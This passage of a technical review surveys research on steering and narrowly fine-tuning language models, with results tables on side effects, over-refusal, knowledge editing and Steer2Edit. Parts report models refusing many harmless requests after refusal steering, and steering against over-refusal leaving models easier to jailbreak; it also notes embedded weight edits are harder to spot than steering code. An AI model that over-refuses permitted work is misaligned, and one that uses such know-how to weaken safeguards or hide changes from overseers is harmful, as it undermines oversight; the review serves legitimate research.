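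Comparing the highest- and lowest-ranked features also overstates the method's benefit, because someone choosing features without it would get a mixture, not the worst ones. The regression has to be trained on features already steered in the same model. When Duan switched to a Llama SAE with four times as many features, the predictions still worked reasonably well, but the advantage in the second experiment was in stability instead of collateral. A developer would therefore need to repeat the exercise for each model and SAE.

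Duan's steering strength of 1 is another limitation. It is tiny compared with the residual-stream vectors that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in Gemma-2-2B, so the steering may be far weaker than the kind that visibly changes a model's answers. The experiment tried other strengths only in GPT-2, where the clean group's collateral advantage had already weakened at a strength of 2.

### The 2024 case studies

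Two earlier case studies looked for side effects in the model's answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. The range of steering strengths over which accuracy on MMLU held up well was −5 to 5 for all 29 features.

Steering had side effects even at strengths between −5 and 5. Raising the strength of a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%. A capability benchmark like MMLU would not have detected these side effects.

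Anthropic also found two features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, that tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of the test. Steering with the multiple perspectives feature at a strength of 5 reduced the age bias score by 17% without hurting accuracy. The measurements were noisy, with 10 sampled answers per question. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the effects of rewording the prompt were about as specific as those of steering. If so, some of the side effects may come from how the model links these topics, in which case a different method of control would have them too.

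O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found much greater damage. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse dangerous requests more often. They listed the features that were active while it refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, tested which ones increased refusals, and clamped the most effective one to a high value.

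| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Safety instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering a refusal feature predictably makes a model refuse too much. It also lowered scores on general knowledge and maths, which is harder to explain because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers to those tests. Accuracy fell in every main subject area of MMLU, and the steered model became much more likely to pick answer C. The SAE's reconstruction error can't be responsible, since they added it back. Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 was a particularly poor trade-off, as the model refused 5 percentage points more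 of the unsafe requests but lost 23 points of MMLU accuracy.

To test whether refusal was a special case, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy in the same model. This could lower the scores even more, and in one answer the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a refusal feature also reduced its MMLU accuracy, from 68.0% to 59.1%, so the problem isn't confined to one feature or one model. But they used a fairly small SAE, with 24,576 features, and note that a larger one might offer more precise features. They also suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious, so that ordinary questions wouldn't be steered.

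Later results on bias are not much more encouraging. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, concluded that SAEs may help identify when a clinical model relies improperly on demographic information, but that steering to reduce the bias is of marginal use in realistic tasks. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined errors caused by a misleading cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion. Steering away from the bias corrected 7–20% of these errors while preserving at least 90% of the answers that were already right. Whether this is a net improvement depends on how common the errors are. If a model has 800 right answers and 100 such errors, correcting 20 errors but losing 5% of the right answers would leave it with 20 fewer right answers overall.

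### Three kinds of specificity

An intervention is specific if it changes only what it is meant to change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide this into three requirements:

- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities, such as answering MMLU questions.
- **Control specificity:** behaviour closely related to the target stays the same. If the aim is to stop a model from refusing harmless requests, it should still refuse harmful ones.
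- **Robust specificity:** that related behaviour also survives a change in the inputs, for example when someone words a harmful request so as to get around the model's safeguards.

Most earlier work on steering checked only the first of these, if any. Goyal and Daumé tested all three on over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used learned steering vectors rather than SAE features, partly because of the AxBench result.

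They tested five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the results below, every method had a way to protect justified refusals, either through extra training examples of harmful requests paired with refusals or through its design. One method, partial orthogonalisation, learns one direction for over-refusal and another for justified refusal. It removes from the first direction whatever it shares with the second, then removes the remainder from the model's activations. The table shows this method's results before and after steering.

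| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | MMLU accuracy | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.54 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 0.96 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

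A jailbreak here is text placed before the request that is meant to make the model ignore its safety training. The researchers combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests, and another model scored how harmful the answers were. Safety is 1 minus that score.

In the first three columns, the steered models complied with more harmless requests, kept their general knowledge, and were about as safe as before on plainly worded harmful requests. But all four models became less safe when a jailbreak preceded the same kind of request. Their safety scores fell by between 0.05 and 0.30 in all 20 combinations of model and method. The paper's text gives the drop for Llama 8B as 35–55%, relative to that model's starting score of 0.55.

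There were also a few failures on the other two requirements. One method cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 0.29, and another cut Llama 8B's safety on plain harmful requests by 0.10. A developer who ran the usual tests would have caught these exceptions but missed the weakness to jailbreaks.

Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on a document in the prompt where it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models were still fluent and could still answer from memory when there was no document, but irrelevant or misleading text in the prompt misled them more often.

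These results are hard to compare directly with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose steered model lost general ability and became more resistant to jailbreaks. They steered a model towards refusing, while Goyal and Daumé steered models away from it. The two teams also used different steering strengths and found their directions in different ways. Together, the papers don't settle whether SAE features cause more general damage than learned vectors, but they do show that good results on one kind of specificity don't guarantee good results on another.

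### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

A pretrained model has learned only to predict text, while a fine-tuned model, such as the assistants people use, has been trained further. In 2025, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared the effects of steering both kinds of model against social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate scores hid this difference.

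The hypothesized explanation is that fine-tuning makes the activations more anisotropic, meaning that they vary mostly along fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. If the finding holds more widely, a direction tested in a pretrained model would need new tests in the assistant built from it. The finding would also limit what one can conclude from Duan's predictions, since those four models appear to be pretrained versions.

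### Counting the answers that get worse

An average score can hide side effects even on the task that steering is meant to improve, because new errors cancel out against corrections. Cho and colleagues, who choose features by their correlation with right answers, measure this with the Side Effect Ratio:

$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{right answers that became wrong}}{\text{all answers that changed for better or worse}}$$

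A ratio of 0 means that every such change was a correction. At 0.5, errors and corrections balance and accuracy stays the same.

On MMLU, fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B corrected 1,616 wrong answers and made 1,108 right answers wrong, so 41% of these changes were for the worse. Steering with one feature per layer corrected 697 and made 182 wrong, so 21% were for the worse. The net gains were almost identical, at 508 answers for fine-tuning and 515 for steering, but fine-tuning changed about three times as many answers. Steering is clearly better for someone who relies on the model's existing right answers. This is the most favourable result for SAE steering among the studies of side effects described here.

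The advantage depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro the ratios were nearly equal, at 0.44 for steering and 0.46 for fine-tuning. On GSM8K, steering with one feature per layer had a ratio of 0.74, worse than fine-tuning's 0.65, although testing the features beforehand reduced it to 0.59. Cho and colleagues' claim that their method has a lower ratio than fine-tuning on every task is true only of the variant with tested features, and they mostly compare the other variant with fine-tuning. The ratio also covers only the benchmark being run, so it doesn't measure effects on other behaviour. A model could have a ratio of zero on MMLU while becoming easier to jailbreak.

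Their experiment with different strengths shows what this can miss. They steered Gemma-2-2B towards refusing harmful requests at up to twice the standard strength.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5× | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1× | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5× | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2× | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

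At the standard strength, refusals of harmful requests rose by 14 percentage points and refusals of safe ones by nearly 20, so it's hard to call the effect targeted, as Cho and colleagues do. They also regard this strength as the best compromise. Between 1× and 1.5×, only refusals of safe requests increased.

At 2×, the model collapsed and its refusals almost disappeared, yet MMLU accuracy was only about 2 points below normal, probably because an MMLU answer is a single letter, which leaves little room for the text to become incoherent. Side effects are easier to see in longer outputs. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a system that generates hypotheses about how an intervention has changed a model's behaviour and then tests them. Its case studies include knowledge editing and unlearning, which change a model's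 weights. On one dataset, the system confirmed an average of 41 hypotheses, including side effects that single-token tests could not detect.

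## Fine-tuning a small part of the network

Unlike steering, surgical fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the model, but it trains only a few weights in the hope of preserving what the others do. The term comes from image recognition, though most of the work below trains attention heads in fairly small language models.

### Tuning one block of layers

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, defined surgical fine-tuning as training a small contiguous set of layers while freezing the others. If a network has $n$ layers with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, and $S$ is the chosen set of layers, training solves

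$$\min_{\theta_i,\; i \in S} \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{target}}(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{target}}$ is the error on the new examples, and every layer outside $S$ keeps its old parameters. Developers already used a version of this when they tuned only the last few layers, on the theory that earlier layers hold general features worth keeping. Lee and colleagues also tried the reverse, tuning early layers and freezing the later ones.

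In one study, researchers adapted image classifiers trained on one dataset to a small number of images that differed systematically from it. The best part of the network to tune depended on how the images differed.

| What changed | Example | Best part to tune |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The same kinds of photo with added noise | First block of layers |
| The features | The same classes with different members, such as other kinds of vegetable | A middle block |
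| The output | The same photos with the labels reversed, so that 0 becomes 9 | Last layer |

On corrupted photos, tuning only the first block beat full fine-tuning by almost 3% on average. On medical images from different hospitals, tuning only the first embedding layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for full fine-tuning. On satellite images, tuning the last three attention blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9%. On every dataset, at least one block beat full fine-tuning, although this slightly favours the blocks because it compares full fine-tuning with the best of several.

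Freezing helps mainly because the new data are scarce. With only about 1,000 corrupted images, full fine-tuning can fit them by altering layers that already worked well, and the model then does worse on images it hasn't seen. Lee and colleagues proved that this can happen in an idealised two-layer network. In their experiments, the advantage of tuning only the first block shrank as the amount of data grew, which fits this explanation. The difference was largest when the classifier kept adapting to corrupted photos without labels. Updating all the weights reduced its accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

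It's less obvious which layers to tune in a language model. A tendency to refuse harmless requests, for example, isn't clearly a matter of the input or the output. Lee and colleagues tried choosing layers automatically by the size of their gradients. This could beat full fine-tuning but not a good choice by hand. Later methods use mechanistic interpretability to find the relevant components, and can select single attention heads or neurons rather than whole layers.

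### Masking the gradient

The general procedure is to locate the components that matter for the behaviour, freeze all the others, train, and compare the result with that of training a random set of the same size.

Blocking the changes takes one extra multiplication. Ordinary training moves the weights $\theta$ a small step against the gradient $g$. A mask $m$ holds a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each weight that may not:

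$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot g)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose the weights are (0.50, −0.20, 0.80), the gradient is (2, −1, 3) and $\eta$ is 0.1. An ordinary step gives (0.30, −0.10, 0.50). A step with the mask (1, 0, 0) gives (0.30, −0.20, 0.80).

Freezing a whole matrix doesn't require a mask. But the heads in a layer usually share matrices, so training one head requires masking the gradient for the other heads' slices. Some optimisers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. The software has to exempt the frozen weights from this, or they will change.

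Without a comparison against a random set, a good result is only weak evidence that locating the components helped. Training any 2% of a model gives it less room to overfit and overwrites less of what it had already learned, so an arbitrary 2% might have done just as well.

### Amplifying a circuit for mathematics

*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of training to make models better at school mathematics. Their benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, contains 100 templates for word problems, with 50 versions of each.

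A solution to such a problem may run to dozens of tokens, so the first task is to find where it goes wrong. For each problem, the researchers collect one right and one wrong solution, one generated greedily, by always taking the model's most likely next token, and the other by random sampling. They then feed the model longer and longer beginnings of the sampled solution and have it finish greedily each time. The first token that flips the final answer is the pivotal token. In a problem about absent pupils, the solution was correct up to the words "6 girls were absent, but". Continuing with "the" led to the right answer, while "no" led to a wrong one.

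The second step finds components that favour the right token. The researchers keep the weights fixed and give each attention head's query, key and value parts, and each MLP neuron, a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1. A component with output $h_i$ now produces $(1 + m_i)h_i$, so at $m_i = 1$ its output doubles. They train these numbers to minimise

$$-\left(\ell_{\text{desired}} - \ell_{\text{undesired}}\right) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

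where the two $\ell$ terms are the model's scores for the right and wrong tokens. The first part rewards a preference for the right token, and the second penalises selecting many components. In the final step, the researchers remove the scaling and train the selected components themselves for up to 50 steps, again to widen the gap between the two scores. They keep whichever version does best on separate validation problems.

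| Model | Before | Selected components trained | All components trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% (1.59% of components) | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% (0.17%) | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% (0.25%) | 80.6% | 74.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% (0.44%) | 78.4% | 79.7% |

The paper's abstract reports the largest gain, 11.4 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B, and claims that the method changes as little as 1.59% of components. Among these four models, 1.59% was actually the largest share changed.

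The method in the fourth column uses the same pivotal tokens but lets every component change, and it does about as well as the restricted version. The choice of tokens therefore seems to matter much more than the choice of components. When the researchers instead used the first token where the two solutions differed, which might be a comma, the restricted method's gain in Gemma-2-2B fell from 11.4 points to 2.9. LoRA, trained on the ordinary problems, gained more than the restricted method in two of the four models, but it was sensitive to the learning rate. In OLMo-2-7B, the worst rate lowered accuracy to 44.2%.

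Even if restricting the update doesn't improve accuracy, it might protect other abilities. Prakash and colleagues checked this on MMLU and on two tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness. The restricted models' scores barely changed, but the unrestricted models' scores also barely changed when training used the pivotal tokens. The best evidence for protection comes from training with the cruder choice of tokens, where Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on the knowledge test without the restriction and 0.4 with it. They didn't test a random set of components for comparison, so even this benefit could come from changing fewer components rather than from changing the right ones.

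The share of components also understates how much of the model changed, because a neuron and a head's entire query matrix each count as one component. Gemma-2-2B has 208 query heads, and the method selected about 180 of them. With the selected key and value heads, that makes 316 matrices of 2,304 by 256 numbers, or roughly 7% of the model's 2.6 billion weights.

### Adapting a sentiment circuit to new languages

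*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) did include the comparison with other components. Its method, Circuit-Targeted Supervised Fine-Tuning (CT-SFT), starts from a model that can already classify Indonesian texts as positive, neutral or negative. The method locates the attention heads responsible for this classification, then trains them on 25 to 100 examples in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau, four other languages of Indonesia with little labelled text.

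Everyday text doesn't come in the closely matched pairs that suit activation patching. The researchers instead average each head's activation over 75 Indonesian texts, with equal numbers of each label. On any given text, they take the head's deviation from this average and calculate what the deviation contributes to the score of each label. A head's relevance is

$$R = \beta(\text{correct label}) - \text{average of } \beta(\text{other labels})$$

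where $\beta$ is the contribution. If a head adds 0.9 to the correct label "positive", adds 0.2 to "neutral" and takes 0.1 from "negative", its relevance is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. A head that raises all three equally scores zero, however active it is. The researchers keep the top tenth of heads, work backwards to the earlier heads that feed them, and prune those that contribute little. In Llama-3.2-1B this left an average of 63 heads out of 512. Training them along with LayerNorm, the model's rescaling steps, changes about 2.4% of the parameters.

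Replacing these heads' activations with their averages reduced accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, compared with 14% for the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. The pruning step partly optimised for this measure, but the gap also held in the four new languages, where the average reductions were 33% and 14%. The circuit therefore seems to account for much of the model's ability to classify sentiment.

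The researchers then trained the circuit and three other sets with the same number of heads: random heads from outside it, heads with relevance near zero, and the heads with the most negative relevance. They tested the models on the new languages, and also tested whether they could still classify sentiment in Indonesian and how well they classified emotions and topics. In each cell below, the first number is for Llama-3.2-1B and the second is for Llama-3.2-3B.

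| What they trained | New languages (%) | Indonesian (%) | Emotions (%) | Topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8 / 30.1 | 73.5 / 56.0 | 41.3 / 34.5 | 51.3 / 20.0 |
| Circuit heads | 54.4 / 58.7 | 69.5 / 77.0 | 40.2 / 36.8 | 69.3 / 68.5 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6 / 58.7 | 70.3 / 77.1 | 36.1 / 33.5 | 64.3 / 70.3 |
| Heads near zero | 50.5 / 58.0 | 65.5 / 76.3 | 39.4 / 30.9 | 58.7 / 45.3 |
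| Most negative heads | 53.2 / 59.7 | 69.7 / 76.7 | 32.9 / 34.9 | 69.2 / 58.1 |
| LoRA adapters | 50.3 / 55.1 | 73.0 / 73.1 | 41.1 / 38.2 | 48.5 / 32.4 |
| All weights | 55.3 / 60.1 | 62.4 / 71.5 | 6.1 / 1.0 | 12.2 / 5.0 |

The largest difference by far is between training all the weights and training any small part of them. Full fine-tuning did slightly better than training only the circuit on the new languages, but it ruined the model's ability to classify emotions and topics. An accuracy of 1% is well below guessing, so the model was probably answering with sentiment labels regardless of the question. The smaller model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity on Indonesian Wikipedia rising from 14 to 136. Nur'aini and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, and a lower one might have made full fine-tuning less destructive.

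The differences between the circuit and the random heads are much smaller. They did about equally well on the new languages. On emotions, the circuit lost 1 point in the smaller model while the random heads lost 5, and the circuit also did better in the larger model. But the random heads kept Indonesian sentiment at least as well, and on topics they were 5 points worse than the circuit in one model and 2 points better in the other. The paper's claim that CT-SFT most consistently avoids forgetting is fair in comparison with full fine-tuning, but the evidence for it over random heads comes mostly from the emotion test.

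Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that training random heads preserves Indonesian well because it leaves the original circuit unchanged and uses spare capacity elsewhere. They also point out that choosing heads outside the circuit still requires finding the circuit first.

The topic scores are a poor measure of forgetting, since training any of the sets of heads raised the 1B model's score. Before training, the 3B model scored only 30% on the new languages, no better than chance with three labels to choose from. Part of what the models learned in training was probably to reply with a valid label. If so, a lower topic score may mean that a model learned less about the format rather than that it forgot more about topics.

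Training LayerNorm was mostly unnecessary. Training the circuit's heads without it lowered performance on the new languages by 0.2 points and kept Indonesian accuracy about 2 points higher.

### Guiding LoRA with a circuit

Circuits can also guide where to put LoRA's trainable parameters. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the circuits for several kinds of arithmetic before and after fine-tuning, then gave a higher rank, and so more trainable parameters, to adapters in the layers whose connections had changed most. This improved performance by an average of 2.46% over standard LoRA with a similar number of parameters. The method requires an initial fine-tuning run to find which connections change.

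Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, use circuits to edit facts. After an ordinary edit, a model may give the new answer when asked directly but fail to use it in multi-step reasoning. If the edit changes a football coach's citizenship, for example, the model should also change its answer about who is head of state of his country. Their method, MCircKE, takes a multi-step question like this, estimates how much each connection between components contributes to the answer, and keeps the few thousand strongest connections as the circuit. It then attaches LoRA adapters only to the components in that circuit.

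On chained questions, MCircKE raised GPT-2 Large to 50.4% accuracy. ROME reached 15.0%, and the best earlier method 35.0%. Part of the lead over ROME may come from extra information, since MCircKE finds its circuit with a chained prompt about the same facts. The researchers also compared different places to train on 1,000 of the edits:

| Where they trained | Direct questions | Chained questions |
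|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| The full network | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| MLPs only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |

This is the strongest evidence among these studies that location affects whether an edit succeeds. The random set had as many connections as the circuit but may not have had as many trainable weights. The experiments also cover only one edit at a time, and many edits in sequence might interfere if they share heads.

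### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

All these methods are based on the assumption that the place where a model computes something is a good place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that it did not hold.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that the developers of ROME had used to choose which layers to edit. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

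$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring the layers around layer 6 brought the probability back to 0.3, the effect there would be about 0.32. A high value suggests that those layers carry the fact.

To measure the success of an edit, Hase and colleagues used ROME to replace the true answer with a false one and calculated

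$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where both probabilities are for the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised its probability as far as possible. They did this for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew, editing each fact separately at nine different layers.

ROME normally edits GPT-J at layer 6 because causal tracing points to early layers on average. For many individual facts, though, the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 16 to 20. Editing at layer 6 worked no less well for those facts. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6 was −0.13, although it should have been positive if location mattered, and it was close to zero at most other layers.

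Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and that adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. So some layers are better to edit than others, but tracing a fact doesn't show which. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation presumably comes from the last layer's low scores, which left little for tracing to explain. But ceiling effects can't fully account for the result, because they also found no connection between tracing effects and editing success with other editing methods, models and datasets.

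They then tested whether the assumption would hold if they made the editing task more like tracing. One variant, Fact Forcing, requires the edit to make the model give the true answer even when the subject is noisy. Here the tracing effect predicted editing success to some extent, but ignoring it and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

A plausible explanation is that tracing finds layers from which the right answer can reach the output, whereas an edit only has to add a strong enough signal for a different answer to the residual stream. An edit can do that even at a layer that contributed nothing to the original fact.

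Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) raise a different objection in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, arguing that if a model can't yet do a task, the components that will matter after training may not stand out beforehand. They trained 20% of the weights in Mistral-7B and compared ways of choosing them. On logic and language understanding, weights chosen by their current importance were little or no better than random ones. On arithmetic, they reached 55.8% accuracy, against 43.8% for random weights.

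Choosing the weights after a brief trial run, with 1% of the data and 1% of the learning rate, raised arithmetic accuracy to 87.2%. Chen and colleagues then went further and used the trial to predict each component's importance at the end of training:

$$E_{\text{future}} \approx E_{\text{now}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right] \cdot K\Delta\theta$$

Here $E$ is the importance score, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights during the trial, $K$ sets how far to extrapolate that change, and $S$ is the rate at which the score changes as the weights move. Training only the weights chosen this way gave 98.8%, so the location of the trained weights can evidently affect success when the model has something new to learn. However, training all the weights gave only 15.7% on the same task, so the training settings may have suited small updates.

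The CT-SFT experiments suggest that an edit's location may matter more for what it preserves than for whether it succeeds, which would partly answer Hase and colleagues. In the 3B model, accuracy on the new languages varied by less than 2 points across the four equal-sized sets of heads, while the topic score varied by 25 points and the emotion score by 6. An earlier paper on translation, *Cross-Attention is All You Need* (2021), found a similar pattern. Training only new word embeddings and the part of the model that connects the input text to the output worked about as well on a new language pair as training the model's whole body. It preserved the original language pair much better, but it also changed fewer weights, which could explain some of the difference.

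This reply doesn't fully defend localisation. Hase and colleagues report that their finding holds across several measures of editing, and the measures they define include whether facts about similar subjects stay the same. In CT-SFT, training heads in the circuit also wasn't reliably safer than training heads outside it. When Nur'aini and colleagues moved to a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, training the heads outside the circuit in Qwen2.5-0.5B gave slightly better average results on both the new languages (64.5% against 63.5% for the circuit) and English, the language the model had started with (73.3% against 72.0%).

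## Writing a steering direction into the weights

A developer who has a steering direction can make its effect permanent without training. Some of the changes that steering makes to activations have an exact equivalent in the weights, which takes only a few lines of algebra to derive.

### The algebra

Let $d$ be a unit vector in a direction that represents brevity. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) computes such a direction as the difference in mean activations on questions that invite long answers, with and without an instruction to be very brief.

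Suppose a layer adds $Wz + b$ to the residual stream, where $z$ is the input to the matrix $W$ and $b$ is a fixed vector called a bias. Steering with strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha d$ to this:

$$(Wz + b) + \alpha d = Wz + (b + \alpha d)$$

Replacing $b$ with $b + \alpha d$ therefore has the same effect as steering every token. Many current models, including Llama, have no biases here, so the developer has to add one. Changing $W$ alone can't replace the bias, because $Wz$ is zero whenever $z$ is zero.

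Removing a direction does work through the matrix. For the output $h = Wz$, the ablation formula becomes

$$h' = h - d(d^\top h) = (I - dd^\top)Wz$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and $dd^\top$ is a matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along $d$. The edited matrix is $W' = (I - dd^\top)W$. With the direction used earlier, $d = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, a small example is

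$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\rightarrow\quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0.64 & -2.4 \\ -0.48 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input (1, 0) used to produce (2, 1, 0) and now produces (2, 0.64, −0.48), the same output that ablating $d$ at run time would give.

This stops only one matrix from writing along $d$. To keep the direction out of the residual stream, the developer has to edit everything that writes to the stream: the token embeddings, the output matrix of every attention block, the second matrix of every MLP, and any biases. The stream is the sum of these contributions, so it then has no component along $d$.

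Removing the brevity direction would presumably make answers longer. To shorten them, Glass and colleagues change the sign and add a strength $a$:

$$W' = W + a\,dd^\top W$$

This multiplies the component along $d$ by $1 + a$ rather than adding a constant. A component of zero stays at zero, so the edit can't create a feature the model isn't already using. If the component is negative, the edit makes it more negative.

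### What a permanent edit gives up

An embedded edit adds no overhead at run time and works with ordinary software, but its strength is the same for every request. A service that steers at run time can give one user terse answers and another full ones. To do the same with an embedded edit, the service would need two copies of the model or would have to put the steering code back.

The edit is also harder to see than steering code, which contains the direction and the strength. An edited model file contains matrices of the usual shape with slightly different numbers. Anyone with the base model can find the change, because every column of $W' - W$ is a multiple of $d$. Complete removal also leaves a trace in the edited model itself, because none of the edited matrices can write along $d$ any more. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves traces too.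 It biases a model's activations even on random text, and comparing the model before and after can reveal the subject.

How to undo the edit depends on its form. A developer who knows $\alpha d$ can subtract it from the bias, and one who knows $a$ and $d$ can reverse an amplification. Complete removal discards the component along $d$, so reversing it requires the original weights.

### Steer2Edit

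Both derivations reproduce steering, including its side effects. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, February 2026) argues that ordinary steering has a poor trade-off because it pushes the whole stream in the same way, although a small number of heads or neurons may govern the behaviour. The method uses the steering vector to decide which components to edit.

For each layer, they calculate one difference-in-means vector for the attention output and one for the MLP output. They then score every attention head and every MLP neuron:

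$$g_i = \cos(v_i, W_i\mu_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector, $W_i$ is the component's output matrix and $\mu_i$ is its average input, so $W_i\mu_i$ is what it writes on average. A positive score means that the component tends to push towards the behaviour, and a negative one that it tends to push away. The score determines the size of the edit:

$$\lambda_i = \text{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\alpha,\, 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

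In this formula, $\alpha$ controls how sparse the edits are, and $\rho$ limits their overall size. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, a head scoring 0.30 gets an edit of 3.5, a head scoring −0.20 gets an edit of −1, and a head scoring 0.10 gets no edit because it is below the threshold of 0.16.

The last step sets the direction of the edit. If $d_i$ is $v_i$ scaled to length 1, the change to the component works out as

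$$\Delta W_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\|W_i^\top d_i\|}\, d_i d_i^\top W_i$$

The edit amplifies or suppresses the direction as before, but with a separate strength for each component. Its effect also depends on the input. If a head writes nothing along $d_i$ for a token, the edit changes nothing there, whereas a constant push affects every token equally. The method needs no training, but it requires a search over $\alpha$ and separate values of $\rho$ for heads and neurons.

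Sun and colleagues compared it with three ways of steering at run time. At matched performance on unrelated tasks, they report an average advantage over the strongest of these of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening a model's reasoning. Safety here means refusing harmful requests that come with a jailbreak. Comparing the edited models with the unedited ones gives a more mixed picture:

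| Model | Target | Target score | Accuracy on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Safety | 49.9% → 88.2% | 35.5% → 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | Safety | 66.6% → 97.0% | 51.8% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Safety | 73.9% → 98.2% | 76.6% → 76.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Truthfulness | 40.3% → 53.1% | 65.8% → 62.7% |

The Qwen result is very good, but the 70B model lost almost a third of its accuracy on unrelated tasks. Moderate steering of that model reached only 78.9% safety but kept accuracy at 48.1%, a trade-off some developers would prefer. The edit seems more selective than steering. In Llama-2-7B, the edit raised refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from 60.1% to 66.4%, while steering strongly enough to reach 80.1% safety raised them to 76.0%.

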